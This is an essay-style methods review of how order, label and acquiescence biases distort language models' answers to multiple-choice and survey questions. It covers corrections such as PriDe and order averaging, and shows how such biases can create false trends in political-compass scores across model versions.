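*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) compared random and balanced orders in models that grade texts on a five-point scale. Each grade had its own description, so the grades could be shuffled more freely than the steps of an agreement scale. Ten random orders did about as well as ten balanced ones in 10 of 12 comparisons. Balanced orders did detectably better than a single fixed order in 8 of the 12, mostly with the models that had the strongest position bias. With about ten orders per item, using several orders seems to matter more than balancing them exactly.

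### Labels crossed with positions

In the designs so far, each letter can stay on the same line in every form. Crossing labels with positions lets the two vary separately, which takes four forms with two options. With n options, a researcher can rotate the order and the letters independently, so that each option appears once with every combination of line and letter across n² forms.

If the bias is additive, this gives the same estimate of stance as simple rotations. The extra calls are worthwhile when the researcher wants to know whether the bias comes from an option's line or its letter, for instance before choosing a format for a new questionnaire.

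Experiments can also cross other features of the prompt. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, reports that Brucks and Toubia crossed five features with two versions each, producing 32 forms of the prompt. GPT-4 chose the same position in the list up to 91.67 per cent of the time, and the bias disappeared only when the results were averaged over all 32 forms.

### PriDe: estimating the bias once

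Telling a model to ignore the order does not replace these designs. Zheng and colleagues added a note to GPT-3.5 Turbo's instructions saying that the options had been shuffled and that it should consider them fairly. On MMLU, the imbalance in accuracy between letters rose from 5.5 to 6.1 points.

Their alternative, which they published in 2023, is *PriDe*, short for "debiasing with prior estimation". It measures a model's preference for each letter on a small sample of questions, then removes that preference from the answers to all the others. PriDe assumes that the observed probability of a letter is a product:

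observed probability = prior for the letter × probability of the option from its content / Z

The *prior* is the model's preference for the letter regardless of which option it labels, including any preference for the line the letter is on. Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

To estimate the prior, the researcher asks a sample of the questions, perhaps 5 per cent, in every rotation of their options. For each sampled question, the researcher averages each letter's log probability over the rotations. Each option appears once under each letter, so content adds the same amount to every letter's average, and any difference between the averages comes from the prior. The researcher then converts the averages back into probabilities to get a prior for each sampled question, and uses the mean of these priors for the rest of the test.

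The model then answers each remaining question once. The researcher divides the probability of each letter by its prior and rescales the results so they add up to 1. The table shows this step for an invented question with four options.

| Letter | Observed | Prior | Observed / prior | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.25 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.50 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
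| D | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.13 |

Dividing each ratio by their total, 3.75, gives the last column. The correction changes the answer from A to B because the model picks A so readily that 0.5 is only slightly more than expected.

With four options and a 5 per cent sample, PriDe needs an average of 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.15 calls per question, compared with 4 for rotations and 24 for all orders. Zheng and colleagues tested PriDe on 20 models. The table gives average changes in percentage points on ARC, which has four options, and on CommonsenseQA, which has five.

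| Method | ARC: calls | Imbalance | Accuracy | CommonsenseQA: calls | Imbalance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotations for every question | 4 | −8.6 | +5.7 | 5 | −11.2 | +7.9 |
| PriDe, 5% sample | 1.15 | −5.6 | +1.3 | 1.2 | −6.9 | +1.7 |
| PriDe, 40% sample | 2.2 | −7.3 | +2.9 | 2.6 | −8.9 | +4.0 |
| PriDe, 80% sample | 3.4 | −8.5 | +4.9 | 4.2 | −10.7 | +6.6 |

With a 5 per cent sample, PriDe achieved about two thirds of the reduction in imbalance that came from rotating every question, with less than a third of the calls. With the same 1.15 calls per question, a researcher could rotate only 5 per cent of the questions, leaving the rest uncorrected. PriDe also did better than averaging over all orders when few calls were used, though Zheng and colleagues made that comparison only on four-option tests because the 120 possible orders of a five-option question required too many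 calls.

The correction can also increase a small imbalance. PriDe with a 5 per cent sample raised the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2's imbalance on ARC from 2.3 points to 5.2. Rotations left it at about the same level.

PriDe is also less efficient for models that return only text. Zheng and colleagues collected 100 replies to each prompt to estimate GPT-3.5 Turbo's probabilities. *GYROval* calls permutation the only workable remedy for such models. That seems too strong, since PriDe reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's imbalance on MMLU from 5.5 to 2.8 points, although rotations reduced it further, to 1.1.

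### Using PriDe on opinion questions

All of these tests used questions with known answers. Zheng and colleagues found that a prior estimated on one subject usually worked on another, but accuracy could fall slightly when the subjects were very different. They recommend re-estimating the prior when the type of question changes. Opinion items differ more from school science questions than the tested subjects differed from one another, and a model's preference for a letter or position can also change with the labels and the rest of the prompt.

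Correcting with a poorly matched prior can be worse than not correcting at all. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* divided each model's answers by that model's own prior, which made the choice of letters more even. Dividing by the same numbers assigned to the wrong letters made the choice less even.

Rating scales pose another problem for PriDe, which needs every option to appear under every letter. If a scale is shown only forwards and reversed, the middle option, "Neither", is always labelled C. When a model favours "Neither" for its meaning, PriDe would treat part of that preference as bias towards the letter C and remove it.

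A researcher could avoid this by measuring the prior with prompts that have no content. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) did something similar for survey questions. Models strongly preferred positive wordings such as "very important" and gave almost no probability to some options that contained the word "rather". The study estimated how likely each wording was in a neutral context, divided each option's probability by that estimate and rescaled the results. Shuffling the options can't remove this kind of preference, because the wording moves with the option.

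Dividing by a very small prior is risky because the correction can then favour an option that the model almost never chose. For example, an option with a prior of 0.001 and an observed probability of 0.002 has a ratio of 2, while an option with a prior of 0.5 and an observed probability of 0.6 has a ratio of 1.2.

### Later corrections

Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025), in *SCOPE*, also measure a model's position preferences with empty prompts, but they use the results to put the correct answer more often in positions the model tends to avoid. This reduces lucky guesses. Opinion questions have no correct answer, so only the measurement step applies to them.

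In a preliminary experiment, Jeong and colleagues removed the labels and shuffled the options for Claude 3 Haiku on MMLU. Each change alone made the choices more even and had little effect on accuracy, which was 67.6 per cent originally, 67.1 per cent without labels and 64.6 per cent with shuffled options. Both together gave the most even choices, but accuracy fell to 23.8 per cent, about what random guessing would achieve. They take this as a sign that the model had relied on shortcuts. Since each change alone had so little effect on accuracy, a mistake in matching answers to options seems at least as likely. In either case, an even spread of choices does not show that the answers reflect content.

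*One Bias Score, Two Factors* explains why two corrections can achieve similar scores but change different things. It separates the *flip rate*, the share of questions on which the chosen option changes between rotations, from the *skew*, how unevenly the answers to those questions fall across the letters. Over a full set of rotations, the unevenness of all the answers is exactly the flip rate times the skew. A question whose chosen option never changes adds no unevenness, because that option appears under each letter once.

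The study compared PriDe-style correction with a method that multiplies each option's probability in one order by its probability in the reversed order. It used 41 versions of openly available models and 12 tests. Both methods roughly halved how much accuracy changed when the correct answer moved from letter to letter. The correction mainly reduced the skew and left nearly all the flips, while combining the two orders removed about a third of the flips, though some of those questions ended up with a consistent wrong answer. Applying the correction before combining the orders reduced both the skew and the flips.

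This suggests using PriDe for questionnaire totals over many items and averaging over option orders for individual items, because a researcher who reports that a model supports a certain policy needs the answer to that one question to be stable.

### Training models to ignore order

A developer can instead try to remove the bias from the model itself. The simplest way is to show each training question with its options in several orders. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, went further and rewarded models for consistency across option orders.

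Their method builds on GRPO, a training technique in which a model answers the same prompt several times and learns from the answers that earn more than the group's average reward. Ordinary GRPO treats two orders of a question as unrelated prompts. The new version puts answers to all the orders into one group, so it compares each answer with answers to every order. An answer also gains a point if it selects the group's most common option and loses one otherwise.

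Questions with four options appeared in five orders during training, the four rotations of ABCD and the reversed list, DCBA. The reversed list breaks up the fixed sequence of neighbours that the rotations share. The five orders are not exactly balanced, because A is last in two of them, but this matters less in training than it would when averaging answers across orders. Training on all 24 orders raised the share of questions with a correct majority answer on one test from 75 to 77 per cent, but took nearly five times as much compute.

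The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B. On MT-Bench, the model picks the better of two chatbot replies, and consistency is the share of pairs for which it makes the same choice in both orders. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, consistency is the share of the 24 orders that produce the most common answer, averaged over questions.

| Version | MT-Bench consistency | GPQA consistency |
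|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.2% | 40.0% |
| With PriDe | 46.2% | 49.1% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 80.6% | 55.6% |
| GRPO with grouped orders | 88.0% | 57.2% |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary GRPO, and grouping the orders added a smaller gain. Even after training, the model gave its most common answer to a GPQA question in only about 14 of the 24 option orders on average.

After training, changing the order of options usually caused more inconsistency than changing their labels. On JudgeBench, another test with pairs of replies, the trained model was consistent 79.0 per cent of the time when only the labels changed, but 45.5 per cent when only the order did. Order also caused more inconsistency on five of the other six tests. The exception was PreferenceBench, where consistency was 62.8 per cent when only the labels changed and 66.9 per cent when only the order did. The model was most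 consistent on that test, at 87.2 per cent, when both changed together, as they had in training.

Other developers change how the model reads the options. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (2026) describes systems that process each option using the question but not the other options, and that give every option the same starting position. The order then does not affect how the model processes each option. One such system, Von 1.2, no longer changed any answers on its order test.

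These methods are of little use to a researcher measuring a model that someone else has released. They also need care with opinion questions, which have no correct answer to reward. A developer could reward consistency alone, but the model would then learn to give whichever answer it already gave most often. This could turn a weak leaning into a firm one and change the stance the questionnaire was meant to measure.

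## What does averaging fail to remove?

Permutation averaging removes a position effect exactly only when the effect is additive. If the effect multiplies the odds, the average still favours the option the model would favour without the effect, but it is too close to an even split. Averaging over orders leaves in place any bias that does not depend on order or labels. It also gives the same result for an undecided model as for one that reverses its answer whenever the options move.

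### A pull towards an even split

The *log-odds* of an answer are the natural logarithm of its odds. Log-odds of 0 mean a probability of 50 per cent, and log-odds of 1 mean 73 per cent. Suppose a model's true preference for an option has log-odds of 1, and the option's position adds 2 when it comes first and subtracts 2 when it comes second. The log-odds are then 3 (95 per cent) when the option comes first and −1 (27 per cent) when it comes second. The average of the two probabilities is 61 per cent, well below the true 73 per cent. The table shows the same preference with weaker and stronger position effects.

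| Position pull (log-odds) | Option first | Option second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| 0.2 | 77% | 69% | 73% |
| 1 | 88% | 50% | 69% |
| 2 | 95% | 27% | 61% |
| 4 | 99% | 5% | 52% |

For a preference t and a pull d, the average probability is

average = 1/2 + sinh(t) / (2(cosh(t) + cosh(d)))

The term cosh(d) equals 1 when there is no pull and grows quickly as the pull gets stronger in either direction. The fraction therefore shrinks towards zero but keeps the sign of t, so the average shows which option the model favours but understates how strongly.

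Averaging the log-odds instead gives (3 − 1) / 2 = 1, which corresponds to the correct 73 per cent. With more than two options, the researcher averages the logarithm of each option's probability over the orders, exponentiates the averages and rescales the results to add up to 1.

The two results alone aren't enough to tell which average is right. If the bias is additive, 95 and 27 per cent mean a true value of 61 per cent and a bias of 34 percentage points. But the same bias would raise an option with a true value of 80 per cent to 114 per cent, so a bias this strong can't be additive across a whole questionnaire. The answers to Huang's dilemmas fit the log-odds version better, because changing the form moved them most when a model was nearly undecided.

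Averaging log-odds requires either the model's probabilities or many replies to each form. If the model chooses an option with a probability of 95 per cent, all 25 replies in a sample of 25 will be for that option almost 30 per cent of the time, and the estimated log-odds are then infinite. A common fix is to add half a reply to each option's count, which gives log-odds of 2.8 for 24 replies out of 25 and 3.9 for 25 out of 25. If the log-odds from the other order are −1, averaging gives estimates of 71 and 81 per cent, so a single reply changes the result by ten percentage points. At a temperature of zero, a model normally gives only one answer per form, so replies alone cannot provide usable log-odds.

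### Near-even answers after averaging

This kind of compression may explain why Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found answers spread almost evenly across the options when they averaged over option orders in their 2023 census experiment. They measured evenness by *normalised entropy*, which is 0 when every answer goes to one option and 1 when all options receive equal shares.

The entropy of people's answers varies widely across the census questions. People split almost evenly on sex, for example, while most answer "no" when asked whether they have given birth in the past year. With the options in their original order, the entropy of a base model's answers was similar on both questions and depended mainly on the model's size. After averaging, it was close to 1 for base models of every size on every question.

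This could mean that base models had no stance on these questions, or that they had one that averaging compressed, as in the bottom row of the table above. Entropy does not distinguish these cases well, because it changes little near an even split. A split of 61 to 39 has a normalised entropy of 0.96, so a value close to 1 is consistent with a moderate preference.

The smallest models preferred one letter so strongly that their averaged answers would be close to even whatever their stance, so those averages are weak evidence about it. The larger models are more informative because their weaker preference for A should have left more of any stance visible, yet their averaged answers were also nearly even. Instruction-tuned models' averaged answers varied more from question to question. Their A-bias was about as strong as that of base models, so the extra variation probably came from a stance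 that the base models lacked or held only weakly.

The probabilities that the researchers had already collected could provide a more direct test. For example, suppose a two-option question has a pull of 4 log-odds towards the letter A. A model with no preference between the options chooses A 98.2 per cent of the time in both orders. A model with a preference of 1 log-odds chooses A 99.3 per cent of the time when A is its preferred option and 95.3 per cent when A is the other option. Averaging the probabilities of choosing a given option across both orders gives 50 per cent for the first model and 52 per cent for the second model's preferred option, a difference that is easy to dismiss. Averaging the log-odds instead gives 0 and 1, the models' actual preferences.

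A consistent difference of this kind would still not establish a stance, because a model may favour an option just because its wording is common. The preference should also survive rewording, agree with another measure such as ratings, and become easier to see in forms with a weaker bias. If removing the letters weakened the bias and the averaged answers remained even, the case that the model has no stance would be stronger.

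Near-even answers can also make a model seem to resemble a particular group of people. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models appeared closest to whichever groups gave the most evenly spread answers. Santurkar and colleagues had reported in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) that base models were most aligned with people who had lower incomes, were politically moderate, or were Protestant or Catholic. On those polls, these groups' answers were also the closest to an even split. Instruction tuning did not reliably bring the models' answers closer to those of the American population. Even for GPT-4, the closest match, answers were nearer to the census figures than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

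### Reversals that the mean hides

Averaging over both option orders gives 50 per cent for a model that chooses an option in half of its replies under each order, and also for a model that always chooses the option when it comes first and never when it comes second. The average therefore doesn't show that the second model's answer depends entirely on the order. Averaging log-odds doesn't help, because the average of the second model's positive and negative infinities is undefined.

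In *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, Kang (2026) found such firm answers in Qwen3 4B, a small instruction-tuned model. Kang presented 18 pairs of survey and judgment questions in both orders and measured the probability of each answer. On 17 of the pairs, the model gave one answer a probability above 99 per cent in more than half of the measurements. Asking it to reply as a survey respondent changed many answers, but the answers to 7 of the 8 pairs tested this way remained nearly deterministic.

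Thirteen of the pairs had answers labelled A and B. Kang assigned the letters both ways and measured, for each assignment, how much the order of the two questions changed the probability that their answers would differ. On one pair, the result was −0.56 with one assignment and +0.92 with the other. The average, +0.18, looks like a modest effect of question order, but the effect was large under both assignments, in opposite directions. On four of the 13 pairs, swapping the letters changed whether the result passed Kang's test. The study covers a single small model, but the same cancellation can happen in any average. Kang recommends reporting the separate results alongside the combined one.

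With two forms, a researcher can report "61 per cent on average, 95 when listed first and 27 when listed second". With many forms, the standard deviation between them is more practical, but it includes random variation in the replies. If every form had a true value of 61 per cent and the researcher collected 25 replies to each, the results would still have a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. To correct for this, the researcher can subtract the average sampling variance, which is p(1 − p)/n for a form with n replies, from the variance between the forms and take the square root of the result.

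Repeating one form many times does not replace using several forms. In Huang's moral ratings, random variation between repeats accounted for only 9.8 per cent of the variance between forms in the median configuration. In 40 per cent of cases, every repeat of the same prompt produced the same rating. A small margin of error based on repeats of a single form therefore gives little indication of how the answer would change in another form. Huang advises reporting the spread across forms with any result.

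### A pull towards the affirmative answer

Huang uses *verdict attachment* to mean a preference for the affirmative answer, whatever its label. It is similar to acquiescence but separate from any preference for the word "yes".

A balanced set of yes/no questions can't isolate this pull, because "yes" is the affirmative answer whatever the order of the options or the verb in the question. The word part of Huang's yes/no split therefore combines the pull of the word with the pull of the affirmative answer, and it can be close to zero if the two pulls are in opposite directions.

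Letters can separate them, because A means yes in half of the forms and no in the other half. Let y₁ be the share of affirmative answers to "Do you approve?" and y₂ the share to "Do you oppose?", each averaged over letters and orders. Then

pull towards the affirmative = y₁ + y₂ − 1

stance = y₁ − y₂

If a model treats the "approve" and "oppose" questions as opposites, its shares of "yes" answers to the two add up to 100 per cent and its pull is zero. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning had a pull of +0.42 and a stance of about −0.28, which imply that it answered "yes" to about 57 per cent of the "approve" questions and 85 per cent of the "oppose" questions, a total of 142 per cent. With the words "yes" and "no", the total was 97 per cent, which would look like almost no bias.

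The pull appeared with all five sets of labels that Huang tested in full and at all three reasoning settings, and it ranged from +0.16 to +0.42. Claude Sonnet 5 had a similar pull with letters (+0.26 without reasoning and +0.32 at the low setting) and with numbers. It had no clear pull when the labels were plus and minus signs, so its tendency to affirm depends partly on the format.

Question wording also affects the pull. Huang retested three models, including Luna, with a separate question about each course of action. For Luna with letter labels, the pull fell from +0.42 to about +0.13, with a margin of error from −0.03 to +0.28. That range includes zero, so the pull may have disappeared or only become smaller. The fall itself is clearer, because its margin of error excludes zero for all three sets of labels compared. Variation between runs is an unlikely explanation, since about 86 per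 cent of Luna's answers stayed the same when Huang reran identical prompts, and its average stance hardly moved.

The table gives the total of the two "yes" shares for each combination of wording and labels, calculated from Huang's estimates. A total of 100 per cent means no pull.

| Questions | Answers "yes" and "no" | Answers A and B |
|---|---|---|
| "Approve" and "oppose" | 97% | 142% |
| One question about each course | 71% | 113% |

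Rewording lowered the total in both columns, but left a gap of a little over 40 points between them. A steady pull towards the word "no" could explain this gap, and would have hidden the affirmative pull in the original yes/no questions. However, Luna leaned towards "I do" when the labels were "I do" and "I do not", which does not fit that explanation. Answering through letters may itself encourage the model to affirm.

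The pull affects any questionnaire that asks only whether a model approves or agrees. Averaging Luna's lettered answers over orders and labels would put its endorsement of the action at 57 per cent if the question is "Do you approve?", but at only 15 per cent if it is "Do you oppose?". Averaging the two figures, as is done with forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, gives 36 per cent.

### Free-text answers transcribed by a second model

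A researcher can also avoid answer options. Huang gave models the same dilemmas, asked what they would do, and told them not to reply with yes, no or a letter. A second model then read each reply and, without judging the dilemma itself, recorded which course of action the first model chose or that it made no clear choice.

Huang used two such readers, one from the Claude family and one from the GPT family, on 23,035 replies from 21 configurations. They agreed on 99.3 per cent of the 22,741 replies that both classified. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.985. In all 159 disagreements, one reader found a choice in the reply and the other found none. About half of these disagreements came from a single dilemma.

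The readers could have position and label biases of their own, so Huang swapped the order of the courses in their instructions and replaced the category names with neutral labels. Neither change reversed a recorded choice, although a few replies moved into or out of the "no clear choice" category.

Two models could share a mistake, so their agreement alone doesn't show that they read a reply correctly. As a check, Huang classified 120 replies, deliberately including many difficult ones, without seeing the readers' answers. Huang agreed with the Claude reader on 88 per cent of them and with the GPT reader on 78 per cent. Nearly all the disagreements were again about whether the reply had made a choice, and only one was about which course it had chosen. Huang did this check alone and had also designed the study.

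Stances from the free-text answers matched those from the other methods fairly well. In the median configuration, their correlation with the acceptability ratings across the dilemmas was 0.87, and their correlation with the balanced yes/no answers was about the same. A correlation shows whether two methods rank the dilemmas similarly, but it would not reveal a bias that shifted every answer by the same amount.

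Removing the answer options also leaves some effects of form in place. The text of each dilemma never changed, so a model's preference for the course of action mentioned first would still affect its reply. The dilemmas had two clear sides, and prompts such as "You must decide" pushed models to choose one. On an ordinary opinion question, more replies might be classed as "no clear choice", the category where the readers were least reliable. Because the readers recorded only which side a reply took, the method as tested cannot separate "Agree" from "Strongly agree", which a personality or value score requires.

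## Can the biases create a false trend, and how can one tell?

The size of a false trend depends on how much the response bias changes between versions and on how many of the items are reverse-keyed.

### The size of a false trend

For a trait θ, a response bias b and a share r of reverse-keyed items, the earlier formula gives a score of θ + (1 − 2r)b. The difference between two versions is therefore

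change in score = change in θ + (1 − 2r) × change in b

The second term is the false trend. If the trait stays at 3, the midpoint of a five-point scale, while the bias falls from +0.4 in the older version to −0.1 in the newer one, the false trend is −0.5.

| Share of reverse-keyed items (r) | Older version | Newer version | False trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.40 | 2.90 | −0.50 |
| 0.4 | 3.08 | 2.98 | −0.10 |
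| 0.5 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0 |

With no reverse-keyed items, the older version seems to lean one way and the newer one slightly the other. If more than half the items are reverse-keyed, the false trend changes direction, and at r = 0.6 it is +0.10. Two questionnaires about the same trait could therefore show opposite trends for the same pair of versions. Meyer and colleagues similarly point out that a researcher can steer a single model's apparent profile by choosing mostly forward-keyed or mostly reverse-keyed items.

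Repeating the questions or printing the scale in both directions does not remove a false trend that comes from acquiescence.

### False trends in balanced designs

When the bias is not additive, even a balanced design can produce a false trend. In the earlier example of a preference with log-odds of 1, the average over both orders was 61 per cent with a position pull of 2 and 73 per cent with a pull of 0.2. If the pull weakened from 2 to 0.2 between two model versions, support would seem to rise by 12 points with no change in stance.

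Rating scales have the same problem near their ends. In the earlier example, the model's true agreement was 4.8, but the balanced estimate was 4.68 because no answer could go above 5. A newer version with the same stance and no bias would score 4.8, a false rise of 0.12.

In both examples a weaker bias makes an existing leaning look firmer. Across a whole questionnaire, left-leaning answers would move further left and right-leaning answers further right, whereas a real shift to the right should move most answers to the right. A researcher can separate the two patterns by measuring each item's score from the midpoint and fitting

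newer score = c + k × older score

Here c is a shift that all items share, and k is above 1 if answers have spread out from the midpoint and below 1 if they have moved towards it. If the items average −2 in the older version and k is 0.8, the average rises to −1.6 even if c is 0. Random variation in the older scores also pushes the estimate of k below 1, so the researcher should first estimate k between two separate runs of the same version.

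### Published trends in political answers

Several published trends come from the Political Compass, an online test with 62 statements and four answer options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". It scores respondents on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian, each from −10 to +10.

Liu, Panwang and Gu (2025) gave the test to versions of ChatGPT and reported a significant shift to the right, although the models stayed in the libertarian left. Desmarais reports in *ChatGPT may be shifting ‘rightward’ in political bias, study finds* that they repeated the questions more than 3,000 times with each model. GPT-3.5 moved significantly more than GPT-4, according to Gizmodo. The researchers suggested that new training data, interactions with users and updates to the chatbot might have caused the shift. PsyPost quotes them acknowledging that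 they could not isolate every outside variable.

Aksoy, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time*, compared four GPT versions and found the newer ones less left-leaning. They used dated identifiers, model names that each refer to one release. Most of the same team had earlier compared two versions in *Is GPT-4 Less Politically Biased than GPT-3.5?* (Weber, Rutinowski and colleagues, 2024), which gives detailed figures. *Changing Tunes*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, followed chatbots from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for 36 weeks with questions based on real regulatory changes. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Same Model, Different Politics?*, gave the Political Compass test to three GPT versions in more than one language.

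| Study | Versions | Questions and repeats | Reported change | Did the order, labels or direction of the answers vary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Panwang and Gu | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 62 items, over 3,000 repeats per model | To the right; press reports give no size | Press reports do not say |
| Weber and colleagues | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, March 2023 releases | 62 items, 100 runs per model | Economic −6.59 to −5.40, social −6.07 to −4.73 | Methods mention no variation |
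| Aksoy and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 | 4,000 answers, including a personality test | Newer versions less left-leaning; abstract gives no size | Several prompts; abstract does not say how they differed |
| *Changing Tunes* | Chatbots from three developers | 200 questions, weekly for 36 weeks | Small shift to the right; abstract gives no figure | Abstract does not say |
| Levy Yeyati and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 | 62 items, 3 runs in each of 6 roles per language | Depends on the language | Language and item order varied; no variation of the scale described |

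A change in response bias could therefore have caused these trends, but no study in the table shows that it did. The many repeats don't rule it out, because they make the score more precise only for the form of the questionnaire that was used. In the runs by Weber and colleagues, GPT-3.5's economic score had a standard deviation of 0.78, which gives a standard error of 0.08 for 100 runs and would give 0.01 for 3,000.

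### How far a bias could move a Political Compass score

The keying of the Political Compass limits how far a general pull towards agreement could move its scores. Levy Yeyati and colleagues list the points for each answer, using a scoring table from earlier work by Motoki and colleagues. On the economic axis, agreement moves the score to the left for 9 of the 18 items, so 1 − 2r is 0. On the social axis, agreement moves the score in the libertarian direction for 12 of the 43 items, so 1 − 2r is 0.44. The remaining item counts towards neither axis.

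The items carry different weights, so calculating from the points is safer. The next table shows the scores of a respondent who gives the same answer to every statement.

| Answer to every statement | Economic score | Social score |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly disagree | 0.0 | −4.4 |
| Disagree | −0.2 | −2.4 |
| Agree | +0.4 | +2.4 |
| Strongly agree | 0.0 | +4.4 |

A model that disagreed with every item would score as centrist on economics and moderately libertarian on social questions. If a newer version switched 10 per cent of its answers from "disagree" to "agree", spread evenly over the items, its social score would rise by 0.48 and its economic score by 0.06. A change in acquiescence could therefore create a trend on the social axis but is unlikely to explain a large one on the economic axis.

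Weber and colleagues also found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each agreed with 37 per cent of the statements. But GPT-3.5 chose one of the two "strongly" options 31 per cent of the time, compared with only 3 per cent for GPT-4.

This fall in strong answers could account for most of the shift. A respondent who takes the left-wing side of every economic item scores −6.0 with plain answers and −10.0 with strong ones. If the share of strong answers drops by 28 percentage points, evenly across items, the score moves 0.28 × 4.0 = 1.1 points to the right. Weber and colleagues measured 1.2. On the social axis, a respondent who takes the libertarian side of every item scores −5.5 with plain answers and −10.0 with strong ones, so the same drop moves the score by 1.3 points, which matches the measured change. The actual models did not take the same side on every item. Allowing for that reduces the predicted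 shifts to about 1.0 and 1.1 points, roughly four fifths of the measured shifts.

A weakness of this calculation is that the counts and the shift seem to come from different sets of runs. The counts cover 500 runs per model, which matches the default setting plus four settings in which the model played an assigned political role. The shift comes from the default setting alone, where strong answers may have fallen by more or less than the counts show.

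Milder answers may reflect a truly more moderate stance, or just a reluctance to choose the ends of a scale. If the prompt listed the answers in their natural order, the two strong options were on the first and last lines, so a preference for the middle lines would also make answers milder. Reversing the scale would not reveal this preference, because the strong options would still be at the ends. A simple check is to rescore every "strongly agree" as "agree" and every "strongly disagree" as "disagree". Any shift that remains must come from statements on which the versions took different sides. Weber and colleagues have published the models' responses, so anyone can run this check.

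The personality scores from the same study show a similar pattern. GPT-3.5 scored 84.8 per cent on openness, 81.2 on conscientiousness and 85.2 on agreeableness, while GPT-4 scored 75.1, 75.0 and 75.2. If the percentages run from the lowest possible average to the highest, a respondent who chooses plain "agree" for every forward-keyed item and plain "disagree" for every reverse-keyed one scores 75. GPT-4 gave almost no strong answers on this test, so it could hardly have scored above 75. The falls of 6 to 10 points may therefore come from how GPT-4 used the scale. Neuroticism rose from 46.6 to 67.3 per cent, and avoiding strong answers can't explain that rise, because it moves scores towards 50 but not past it.

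*Changing Tunes* reports that the chatbots hedged more over time. More hedging could bring a slightly left-leaning answer closer to the centre, which would look like a small move to the right. Whether this happened depends on how the study scored hedged answers.

### A trend that reverses in another language

Levy Yeyati and colleagues tested all three GPT versions on the same day, 23 January 2026, so changes to the service over time are unlikely to explain the differences. Each score is an average over six roles, one neutral and five representing Argentine political traditions, so it does not describe the model's default answers. The table gives the economic scores. Each score in the French row is the English score plus the reported difference between French and English.

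| Language | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −2.77 | −1.86 | −3.65 |
| Spanish | −1.72 | −2.15 | −3.34 |
| French | −0.52 | −2.53 | −3.75 |

From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, the score moves 0.90 points to the right in English, 0.43 to the left in Spanish and 2.01 to the left in French. A researcher who used only English would report the opposite trend from one who used only French. Translation can slightly change a statement's meaning, but every model version answered the same translations, so the versions must have reacted differently to the change of language.

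The change from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 is more consistent, at 1.79 points to the left in English, 1.19 in Spanish and 1.22 in French. Aksoy and colleagues, by contrast, found that newer versions were less left-leaning, and the assigned roles may explain part of the disagreement. Levy Yeyati and colleagues describe only one version of the answer scale, so a bias in the scale could still produce a consistent change across languages.

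### A comparison that separates real from false trends

To find out whether a trend is real, a researcher can give both versions the same set of forms at the same time. One workable design uses 60 items, 30 forward-keyed and 30 reverse-keyed, on a five-point agreement scale. Each item appears with the "agree" end first and with the "disagree" end first. In each direction, the letters A to E run down the page in one form and up the page in the other. With ten repeats, the number of calls is

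60 items × 2 directions × 2 label sets × 10 repeats × 2 versions = 4,800

The researcher should ask each item in a new conversation, so that earlier answers cannot influence later ones. Weber and colleagues found that correlations between political and personality scores depended on which test came first. The researcher should also mix the calls for the two versions in random order and finish within a week, so that any change in the service or the researcher's software affects both versions about equally.

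One then calculates the change in score separately for each form and each keying. The table shows two invented results. In the real trend, the trait falls by 0.4 and the biases stay the same. In the false trend, the trait stays the same while acquiescence falls by 0.1, the pull of the first line by 0.3 and the pull of the letter A by 0.1. All figures are after reverse-scoring.

| Place and letter of "Strongly agree" | Real trend: forward-keyed | Real trend: reverse-keyed | False trend: forward-keyed | False trend: reverse-keyed |
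|---|---|---|---|---|
| First line, A | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| First line, E | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.3 | +0.3 |
| Last line, A | −0.4 | −0.4 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Last line, E | −0.4 | −0.4 | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Average | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.1 | +0.1 |

A study that used only forward-keyed items on the first form would report −0.4 for the real trend and −0.5 for the false one, so the false trend would look larger. The average over all eight cells is −0.4 for the real trend and 0 for the false one.

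Most real results will combine a change in stance with changes in the biases. If the trait fell by 0.2 and the biases changed as in the false trend, the cells would range from −0.7 to +0.3 and average −0.2. That average would still be a fair estimate of the change in stance, provided the biases are roughly additive.

### Testing whether the change depends on the form

The effect to test is the *interaction* of version with form, the difference between the changes on two forms:

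interaction = (newer₁ − older₁) − (newer₂ − older₂)

In the false trend, the forward-keyed items change by an average of −0.4 when "Strongly agree" is on the first line and +0.2 when it is on the last, so the interaction is −0.6. Half of this, −0.3, is the change in the position pull. Comparing the forms that label "Strongly agree" A with those that label it E in the same way gives an interaction of −0.2, so the letter pull changes by −0.1.

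These tests should use the answers before reverse-scoring. After reverse-scoring, a position pull raises one half of a balanced questionnaire and lowers the other, so the interaction in the total score is zero even if the pull has changed a lot. The change in acquiescence is instead calculated after reverse-scoring, as half the difference between the change on forward-keyed items and the change on reverse-keyed items. In the false trend these changes are −0.1 and +0.1, so the change in acquiescence is −0.1.

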